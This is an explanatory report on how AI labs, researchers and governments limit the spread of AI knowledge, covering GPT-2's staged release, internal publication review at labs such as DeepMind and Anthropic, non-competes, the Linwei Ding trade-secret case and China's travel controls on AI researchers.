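Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI is more like the locks. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and few people would want to give it up. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, noticed a related difficulty. Someone who learns to fake realistic video has no obvious person to warn, whereas someone who finds a bug in Windows can tell Microsoft.

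They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software security. They consider only the security benefits of openness, so a publication that fails their test might still be worth making.

### The framework applied to GPT-2

Withholding the weights of the full GPT-2 model would have made little difference to a state propaganda agency, which could probably have trained its own model for the $25,000 to $50,000 that Shevlane gives as the cost of computing. A teenage troll could not have used the weights until somebody built a website around them. The weights would have been most useful to people between these extremes, such as a spammer who could adapt a finished model but would not have built one.

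Even a spammer would have found GPT-2 awkward to use in February 2019, because users often needed several attempts to get a good passage and had little control over its content. Some researchers concluded that the model was harmless, but within months Grover let users specify a headline and CTRL let them specify a style. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge a model by what others will build from it.

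Releasing the weights would have helped defenders less than the critics supposed. Facebook and other large platforms could train such models themselves, and OpenAI could warn the public without releasing anything. Zellers made the main argument that release would help defenders, which was that a model that writes fake news can also learn to recognise it. Grover spotted text from its own family of models 92 per cent of the time, and OpenAI later built a detector that was about 95 per cent accurate on the full GPT-2.

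A detector that is right about 95 per cent of posts, whether genuine or machine-written, would still be unreliable if few posts were machine-written. If one post in a hundred were, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more. Every platform would also have to run the detector, and its users would have to accept it.

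On security alone, withholding the weights was defensible, though it probably prevented little harm. The access programme was the weaker part of the policy. Researchers could have tested defences without the weights becoming public, but OpenAI named only four partner groups. It therefore missed out on useful knowledge and gave people it had turned away a reason to build their own models.

### What the Partnership on AI asked for

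In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI invited researchers and managers to a dinner to discuss whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. The guests did not agree, although one laboratory leader left keen to consider adding such a check. A longer project followed and produced the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which makes recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

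The Partnership on AI treated openness as the right default for most work, but wanted researchers to consider the options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Researchers could describe an insight but keep the trained model private, or share the model but not the method. They could also give trusted groups access first, or announce a release date so that others had time to prepare. To help researchers anticipate harm, the Partnership drafted a list of questions and suggested a pool of outside experts who would advise under confidentiality agreements.

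It examined whether research leaders should set up internal review, with a quick route for low-risk papers so that staff would not try to avoid the process. It also considered whether publication venues should ask authors to discuss possible harms as well as benefits, which the AI conference NeurIPS was already adopting.

It also described how these measures could undermine one another. A conference that requires authors to share their data might reject a team for responsibly withholding it. A competitor might launch its own system while a careful laboratory was still working on safeguards. Talented young researchers might avoid employers that review papers, because their careers depend on publishing.

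Salesforce tried the advice early on. Before releasing CTRL, it consulted the Partnership's staff, who supplied their questions but did not recommend a decision. Salesforce answered the questions privately, decided to publish, and told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. In the CTRL paper, the company presented this process as an alternative to self-governance that drew on values from across society. But its own researchers, with an in-house ethics team, had made the decision, and outsiders could not check their reasoning.

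### Why researchers accepted or resisted

Shevlane found that companies went along with staged release more readily than universities did. Company managers could block a paper, and companies employed lawyers, policy staff and press officers who worried about releasing something that OpenAI had called dangerous. Universities have little power to stop their academics from publishing. The evidence on companies' motives is limited, however, because researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook who had quietly withheld models did not give Shevlane interviews, and some of the explanations come from OpenAI's own staff.

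The researchers who objected often told Shevlane that control was futile, because somebody else would build the same thing, or that misuse was a matter for governments. They seldom said that AI was harmless. A senior industry researcher could not imagine a harmful model that ought to stay private, since knowledge was ultimately good. A doctoral student in Canada admitted that the work might be "pretty harmful", but thought that others would replace anyone who stopped.

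The way the field works encouraged these views. AI advances through thousands of short papers, so hardly any single paper looks like the dangerous step. One researcher mocked OpenAI by pointing out that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by only 0.8 points. Any claim that a model is dangerous is also a claim that it is impressive, and academics already felt that company laboratories took too much credit. OpenAI made this worse by letting journalists try GPT-2 before other scientists could.

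Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, reported that some critics accused OpenAI of scaring people to win attention, and others said it should rename itself "ClosedAI". The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Critics also feared that secrecy would concentrate power in the few institutions that could afford to build large models. Crootof accepted that a company might use safety as a pretext for protecting its business, but argued that a company can keep a model private and still explain what the model does and why it is withholding it, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible.

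OpenAI's defenders could concede much of this, including that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. A senior employee told Shevlane that the point was to start changing publication norms before new ones were urgently needed, and the same argument persuaded Leahy. It is a good argument for a rehearsal, but OpenAI had not presented February's announcement to the public as only a rehearsal. A warning that is not followed by harm can make people less likely to believe the next one.

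### From staged release to rented access

OpenAI changed how it released its models with GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. It kept the weights private and, from June 2020, sold access to the model so that it could vet developers and monitor customers' requests. Outside researchers could now study a model without having a copy. Replicating GPT-3 also took much longer than replicating GPT-2, because training it required over a hundred times as much computation.

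The paper was harder to contain. OpenAI delayed it by some months and deliberately made it dull, but it still showed every rival that just making language models bigger worked remarkably well. Leahy, by then a full-time AI researcher, thought publishing this finding was potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done.

OpenAI used staged release again for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions, and learned that people were using CLIP to steer image generators, a use that had not been among its staff's main concerns. But staged release works only while the later stages stay private. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) the weights leaked twelve days later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*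 (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it if they published unflattering results.

As of 2026, voluntary restraint is mainly a decision each company makes about its own models. The leading American developers generally keep the weights of their best models private and sell access, and Anthropic went further by restricting Claude Mythos to chosen users. This restraint has lasted partly because it is also profitable, so Crootof's worry about pretexts still applies. The courtesy that Hugging Face and AI21 showed in 2019 has not lasted as well. Developers of open-weight models now publish systems far more capable than GPT-2 without waiting for a rival to go first.

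## Publication review inside AI labs

Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* recalls that technology companies drew many academics into AI research during the 2010s by promising that they could keep publishing. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). ChatGPT's success changed the commercial incentives, and by 2024 the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

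An employer can stop a paper much more easily than the NSA or a conference can. Its managers see the draft first, they control the computers and data that produced the result, and their staff have normally signed contracts that protect confidential work. The managers don't need a statute to block a paper or have to explain the decision to anyone, and outsiders may never learn that the paper existed.

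### Google DeepMind's rules

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, built its reputation on published research such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google researchers also invented and published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, but others profited from it before Google did.

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder in order to protect its lead. It relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Under the rules they described, a paper that might interest competitors goes through a stricter internal review. Its authors need several approvals, as *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) notes, and may have to convince several people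 that the work is worth publishing. A paper on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) must wait six months if the company considers it strategic. Other papers are never published, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that researchers may not publish work that reveals secrets about Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

The burden of proof falls on the author. In the cryptography dispute, by contrast, even the director of the NSA said that the party asking for secrecy should bear it.

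At the pace of progress that the RAND study reported, the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by roughly 40 per cent during a six-month embargo, so a method that cut the cost of training by a third might look unremarkable by the time it was published. The delay would suit a company trying to stay ahead, but would be less welcome to an author hoping for credit, particularly if another group published the same idea before the embargo ended.

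Researchers told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Some staff worried about their careers, which depend heavily on published papers. A former engineer later told Nolan (2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*) that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab" but then had to build products.

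DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. *Shifting Tides*, on joshuaberkowitz.us, summarises a fuller version of the reply, in which DeepMind said that researchers would know early what they could publish and that the lab still put out hundreds of papers a year. Early clarity helps researchers who might otherwise spend a year on a paper that managers will block. The number of papers is a weaker defence, because the complaint was about a small group of papers that were the most valuable or the most embarrassing.

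Some of the criticism of DeepMind's new rules was also exaggerated. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under them. The reported embargo applies to strategic work on generative AI, and a program for predicting protein structures would be of very little use to a rival chatbot maker.

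### Policies justified by safety

*Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a different reason for withholding research. Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks in general, because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The document distinguishes this work from "alignment capabilities" research, which develops ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and from "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work. Anthropic also delayed deploying the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research, until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The statement was still on the company's website in July 2026.

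These categories overlap. Research into a model's internals, for example, counts as alignment science but may also help engineers build better models. When a reader raised such cases, an Anthropic employee answered that the company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. Staff weigh each paper's expected benefit to safety against the risk that it will accelerate capabilities, and difficult cases go to a formal review of information hazards. The employee would not say what the company regards as safe, because discussing it in detail would not be responsible.

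Kosoy (2020) anticipated this problem in *Needed*, a call for shared guidelines among AI safety researchers. In the discussion that followed, Kosoy suggested grading a result by how much progress it makes towards something that powerful AI still lacks, how practical it is, and how surprising it is. Using that scale requires a list of what powerful AI still lacks, which might itself be dangerous to publish. But researchers cannot easily debate or adopt guidelines that they have to keep secret.

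Another participant in the same discussion assumed that the outcome depends on whether knowledge about safety reaches one unknown threshold before capabilities reach another. On that assumption, they proposed that a lab should publish a result only if it adds more safety per unit of capability than other people's research does. Kosoy objected that this rule is too permissive for a lab whose work is usually much safer than average. Suppose the rest of the field adds 10 units of safety and 100 of capability, while the lab's other papers add 20 of each. The combined ratio is 30 to 120, or 0.25. A new paper that adds 3 units of safety and 20 of capability has a ratio of 0.15, which is higher than the field's 0.10, so the rule would allow it. Yet publishing it lowers the combined ratio to 33 to 140, or about 0.24. Nobody can measure these units, but if Kosoy is right, a lab may have good reason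 to withhold a paper that is safer than most of what its rivals publish.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where a researcher later persuaded Connor Leahy to withhold his copy of GPT-2, chose the strictest default. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. The institute feared that its theoretical work might produce insights useful for building more capable AI, and it wanted its researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to share. About two years later, its leaders said that the main research they had kept private had largely failed. Outsiders could not tell whether the secrecy had protected anything dangerous, and other researchers could not learn much from the failure. The institute has since moved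 most of its effort to public communication and policy.

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, an open-source research group, and then Conjecture, a company working on AI safety. Handling dangerous ideas in an open online community had been awkward, and that experience helped motivate Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*. The policy targets information that would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Staff label every project secret, private or public. They may share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups, and they should still use discretion with public ones. Project leaders and a coordinator make many of these judgments.

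Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* adds a rule called "meta-honesty". Employees need not volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if someone asks, they should admit that a policy requires them to hide some things and explain why. The admission does the company almost no harm, since it reveals no method, and it lets outsiders know that the published record is incomplete. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* was still online in August 2026.

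One commenter on Kosoy's post described a weakness that all these policies share. If each researcher decides alone whether to publish, the one with the laxest standards effectively decides for everyone. Consulting senior colleagues fixes this within an organisation, but the organisation with the laxest standards then effectively decides for the rest.

### How much the labs publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", and added papers and research posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. They divided credit for joint work,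 so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper and half the citations.

| Institution | Papers, adjusted for authorship | Citations per paper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 878 | 19 |
| Stanford University | 828 | 24 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

DeepMind published about 15 times as much as OpenAI or Anthropic. Part of the gap is due to size, because both startups were small for much of the period and the count is not adjusted for the number of researchers. The figure for Meta is probably too low, since Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website. The startups' papers were unusually influential, so rivals can still learn a good deal from a small number of publications.

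DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which fits the *Financial Times* account. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published notably less, and a corporate embargo cannot explain the decline at universities. Some of the fall may come from the catalogue or the search terms. DeepMind was also turning from a pure research lab into the maker of Gemini, which would have taken researchers away from writing papers even without an embargo. The count ends just before the press reported the embargo, so it does not cover any later effects.

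*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) gathered more than twice as many web articles (424) as publications (180) from OpenAI's output between 2015 and 2025. The newsletter Analytics Drift reported that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that the makers of the most capable models disclosed the least. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all stopped disclosing the size of their training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also describes an industry that withholds key information. In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was urging academics to publish more openly because the leading AI companies were publishing less.

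Together, these sources make a general decline in openness likely. Only the companies know how many finished papers their reviewers blocked, which is the number that would matter most here.

### Whether commercial secrecy makes anyone safer

A paper on how to train a language model more cheaply would help DeepMind's competitors and less careful developers, and in time it would make misuse cheaper. A reviewer protecting profits and a reviewer worried about safety would both hold it back. The one protecting profits may be more reliable, because that restraint does not depend on anyone's conscience. People who want to slow the spread of capabilities therefore have some reason to welcome commercial secrecy.

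The commercial and safety reviewers would disagree about other papers. A study showing that Gemini performs worse than a rival model contains nothing dangerous, and customers and regulators would want to see it, but a commercial reviewer would have a strong reason to block it. A cheap way to remove the safeguards from another developer's open-weight model may have no commercial value, so the same reviewer might approve a paper describing it. The reviewers would also choose different publication dates. A fixed six-month embargo ends whether or not anyone has built a defence, whereas a safety reviewer would want to know who needed to prepare and how long that would take.

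Reports that DeepMind held back work on flaws in OpenAI's models are troubling because OpenAI's users may have remained exposed to a weakness that a competitor knew about. Withholding the paper did little harm if DeepMind's staff told OpenAI privately, as responsible disclosure would require, but it is unclear from public accounts whether they did.

Strauss and colleagues argue more broadly that companies have financial and legal reasons not to study or publicise problems with their own products. Their keyword search found that only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. Only six company papers covered behavioural risks, including flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or attachment to AI products. The motive is plausible, but these counts are weak evidence of suppression. The universities had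 no product to protect, yet only 6 per cent of their papers dealt with the same subjects, and a missing paper may mean that nobody did the research.

Secrecy about methods can also turn into secrecy about what a company's models can do. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers who were asked whether labs would release models that could do AI research themselves. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected labs to keep such models for internal use and a fifth expected public release. Some thought internal use would speed up a lab's own research, and one called it "a big risk factor, because there's just less information." Others expected commercial pressure, leaks and boasting to reveal what the models could do. These are forecasts from a small sample, but a lab that stopped publishing and kept its best model private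 would give outsiders very little warning.

Publication rules may also cause knowledge to leak by driving researchers to competitors. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 people at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have made the lab less appealing. The rules can hardly be the main cause, since 25 per cent of those who left in the past year, the largest share, went to Anthropic, which has its own policy against publishing capabilities research. Current and former staff also mentioned money, stock in companies about to go public, and low morale. Whatever their reasons, people who leave take with them knowledge that a six-month embargo was supposed to protect.

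Outsiders often cannot tell whether a lab withheld information to protect the public or its business, even within a single document. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company tries to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The public version omits proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. These omissions are all reasonable, but readers cannot tell which motive explains a particular gap. Crootof raised the same difficulty about GPT-2.

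### Disclosure to a regulator

Governments could let labs withhold a result from the public but still require them to disclose it to a limited group. Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to companies' records of how their AI products behave in use. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers who took part would get some protection from lawsuits. The proposal borrows from banking, where firms must confidentially report suspicious transactions to the authorities.

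The same idea would suit blocked papers. A lab that withheld a finding about a serious danger, in its own model or a competitor's, would send the regulator the draft, the reason for withholding it and a date for reconsidering. The regulator could then check whether reviewers were citing safety to hide unfavorable findings, and could make sure that a company was told about a dangerous flaw in its model. Papers that only described a cheaper training method could be exempt, so that the government would not hold a file of valuable secrets that spies would want to steal.

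Some elements of publication review already exist. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing severe risks, has sections on publishing, redacting and externally reviewing risk reports. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports are due every three to six months, and external review is required only in certain circumstances. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, they told the US government before the public and withheld their methods.

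The same commentary raises the question of whether Anthropic phrased many of its promises as soft commitments and aspirations to avoid breaking SB 53 or RAISE, New York's law on advanced AI. Companies might similarly avoid a duty to report blocked papers by stopping awkward projects before anyone wrote a draft. A regulator would therefore need to hear from researchers as well as managers, and the law would have to protect researchers who reported a finding that their employer had never allowed them to write up.

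## Limits on where AI researchers may work and travel

Researchers who leave a laboratory take with them a lot of knowledge that never appeared in its papers. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None built a working one from written descriptions alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and even contact did not always help. Some scientists were holding details back from competitors, but others did not know which features of their own equipment mattered.

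AI papers describe the training run that worked and seldom the ones that failed. A researcher who saw the failures knows which ideas to skip and how to tell early that an expensive run is going wrong. A rival that hires her saves computing time even if she never reveals a secret. The law can forbid her to copy files or explain confidential methods, but it can hardly stop her from avoiding mistakes she has already seen.

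Private employers mostly rely on contracts and lawsuits, which limit what researchers may disclose or, for a time, whom they may work for. China's government also limits whether researchers may leave the country.

### Contracts, notice periods and non-competes

A confidentiality agreement restricts what a departing researcher may pass on but leaves her free to work anywhere. Trade-secret law supports such agreements and also applies to people who signed nothing, such as a rival that knowingly accepts stolen files. In the United States, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others lack it and whose owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Others may lawfully discover the same information independently. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal judge may not forbid someone to take a new job. The judge may attach conditions to the job if there is evidence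 that the person threatens to misuse a secret, but not merely because of what the person knows.

An employer that wants more protection has to delay employees' moves to competitors. One way is a long paid notice period, which the British call garden leave, during which an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll without access to current work and cannot start elsewhere. Another is a non-compete clause, which bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time after the job ends. English courts enforce such a clause only if it is no wider than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information.

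Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that Google DeepMind used non-competes of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain, some of whom spent the time on paid leave. Google said it used the clauses selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, said publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about how to escape their non-competes. He had an interest in the matter, since Microsoft competes with DeepMind for researchers, but a year is a long time to be away from a field that changes this fast.

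The same clause would be unenforceable in California, which has voided almost all non-competes since 1872. Since 2024 its law has also covered clauses signed elsewhere, though an English court need not follow it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California, so employers cannot impose a waiting period on most moves between the leading American labs.

The best evidence on the effects of non-competes comes from other industries. Michigan legalised them in 1985, apparently by accident, and Matt Marx and colleagues compared its inventors with those in states that had kept their bans. Job changes in Michigan fell by about 8 per cent relative to the other states, and by more among inventors with narrow specialisms. AI researchers are also narrow specialists, but companies pay so much for them that a rival may be willing to wait a year for a non-compete to expire.

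A waiting period between jobs is better at protecting specific secrets than at keeping a researcher's judgment from the next employer. After a year's leave, a secret method may already be widely known, but the researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running will have lost much less of its value.

Companies also pay people to stay. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts to stay at*, reports that Google gave leading researchers stock options that vest faster than usual, because competitors were offering enormous pay packages. Google still lost two of its best-known researchers within days of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who helped build its early chatbots, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Kahn doubts that money explains Jumper's move and suspects that Anthropic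 offered better scientific opportunities, which a contract can do little to counter.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Criminal law is most useful against people who take documents. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The files were about the supercomputing systems Google uses to train and run its AI models.

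While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

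Federal agents arrested Ding in March 2024. Prosecutors charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft, each carrying up to ten years in prison, and added charges the following year. In January 2026, after an eleven-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, as *Ex-Google Engineer Guilty of Stealing AI Secrets for China* reported. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years, and prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government.

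On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all the espionage counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence of deliberate collusion with the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions stood. They fall under the same Economic Espionage Act, so the conviction that Toner described to the Senate as the first of its kind still stands for theft, but not for espionage.

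On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

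The prosecution achieved what it did because Ding left a record in Google's own systems. But it came too late to keep the files inside the company, since Ding had finished uploading them almost a year before the arrest and more than three years before the sentence. The case may deter other engineers from copying documents, though the sentence of under a year was far below the statutory maximum.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

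Employers find it harder still to hold a competitor responsible. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI around the same time. xAI claimed two of them had taken source code while in touch with an OpenAI recruiter, but did not say whether the recruiter had told them to, as Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* explains. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because it identified no misconduct by OpenAI itself.

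xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused, and according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) she thought xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued.

In June Lin dismissed the amended complaint and did not let xAI amend it again. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced former xAI engineer Xuechen Li to misuse trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Lin also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported.

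This is one trial judge's reading of one complaint, and it did not settle whether any employee took anything. But if other courts agree, a lab can hire a group of people from a rival and ask them about their old jobs, as long as it does not ask for the secrets. Much of the kind of knowledge that Collins found laser builders passing on in conversation would then spread legally.

### Reported travel controls in China

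For years, Chinese authorities have held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies. Since 2025 they have reportedly extended such controls to private AI companies. Most of what is known about this outside China comes from unnamed sources who spoke to foreign news organisations.

In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the officials worried that travellers might disclose technical information, that American companies might buy valuable Chinese technology, and that the US government might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. Around the same time, staff at DeepSeek, whose R1 model had startled American competitors that January, reportedly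 began handing over their passports.

A more serious case involved Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and has its headquarters in Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in 2025 for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two Manus founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country, though both live in Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In April the Chinese government demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

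Bloomberg reported in May that founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before travelling abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that the criteria were unclear, so an engineer might not know whether her seniority or the subject of her work had put her on the list. The Next Web adds that engineers were giving their passports to their employers, sometimes under what looked like company policy and sometimes under government guidance. An engineer in that position cannot easily tell whether to challenge her employer's decision or the government's.

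In late September Bloomberg reported that some spouses and children of AI and semiconductor executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. According to the summary in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), Bloomberg also said that the measures do not ban all travel and that it is unclear whether they apply to every restricted person's family.

These reports come from several news organisations and are consistent, and the Chinese government publicly blocked the Manus sale, so some system of travel approvals very likely exists. How many people it covers and how often officials refuse permission are much less certain.

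### The published rules

China has also published two regulations that bear on the movement of technical staff. Both cover less than the reported practice.

The first, on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026. Its Article 13 prohibits investors from moving banned technology abroad by sending technical staff overseas, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training. They need a licence to do any of these things with restricted technology. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, which includes a translation, says some observers suspect that the Manus affair added momentum, although neither the text nor the official explanation mentions it. Article 13 is aimed at companies that open a foreign office and send engineers there with their know-how, and it does not obviously cover an engineer who resigns and takes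 a job in California.

The government published the second regulation in late July, and it took effect on 15 September. It lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar a citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken the rules on technology exports in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a translation of the full text, shows that exit bans on two other grounds last six months to three years, while bans on the technology ground have no stated limit. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, except where doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and this exception might well apply to an AI engineer.

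This power covers only people who have broken the rules, so it cannot by itself justify making law-abiding engineers ask permission to travel. China's older exit-and-entry law may justify it, because since 2013 it has allowed government departments to stop citizens from leaving if they think those citizens may endanger national security or interests. However, *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a Taiwanese official said the new regulation would "legalize" border practices that had lacked a legal basis. China's internet regulator responded to public anxiety by saying that the measures target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers.

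As of 6 November, Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, had found no implementing rules for the new exit ban in technology cases and no reports of its use. Hamamoto, whose company sells export-control software, also compared the regulation with American and Japanese law. Both countries regulate the transfer of controlled technology, including deemed exports, but neither has a rule against a person who holds such technology leaving the country.

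### Keeping secrets and keeping people

Travel controls stop only some leaks. An engineer who cannot fly to San Francisco can still make a video call, and both Alibaba and DeepSeek publish papers and release open-weight models. Article 13 covers remote guidance, but officials would struggle to detect it. The controls do prevent chance disclosures at foreign conferences and dinners, which may matter when an insight can be explained in a sentence or two.

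These limits are much better at keeping people in the country. A researcher who cannot leave China cannot join a lab in America, and a foreign company cannot buy a Chinese start-up and move its founders abroad, which is roughly what Meta hoped to do with Manus. If most of a researcher's value lies in tacit expertise, a country can be sure of keeping that expertise only by keeping the researcher.

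The controls may not slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. China most wants to stop researchers from leaving for American companies, whose models are already ahead of China's. A DeepSeek engineer who joined OpenAI would strengthen a lab that already has the most dangerous capabilities, but would not spread them to anyone new. The main argument for China's policy is economic and national advantage. A non-compete at DeepMind has a similar commercial purpose, although it could slow the spread of a dangerous method if the researcher was leaving for a less careful lab.

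The burden on individuals varies greatly from one restriction to another. A DeepMind researcher on paid leave loses time and perhaps some standing, but knew the terms when signing the contract and can ask a court to strike those terms down. The Manus founders went to a meeting and found that they could not go home. When an engineer's spouse needs permission for a short holiday, the restriction also burdens someone who may know nothing about AI.

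The controls also hurt collaboration, because researchers who cannot travel miss the conversations through which tacit knowledge spreads. This harms Chinese science as well as foreign competitors, since the researchers who stay at home also learn less. The controls will also become harder to run as they expand beyond a few DeepSeek employees. According to The Next Web, they may eventually cover several thousand researchers.

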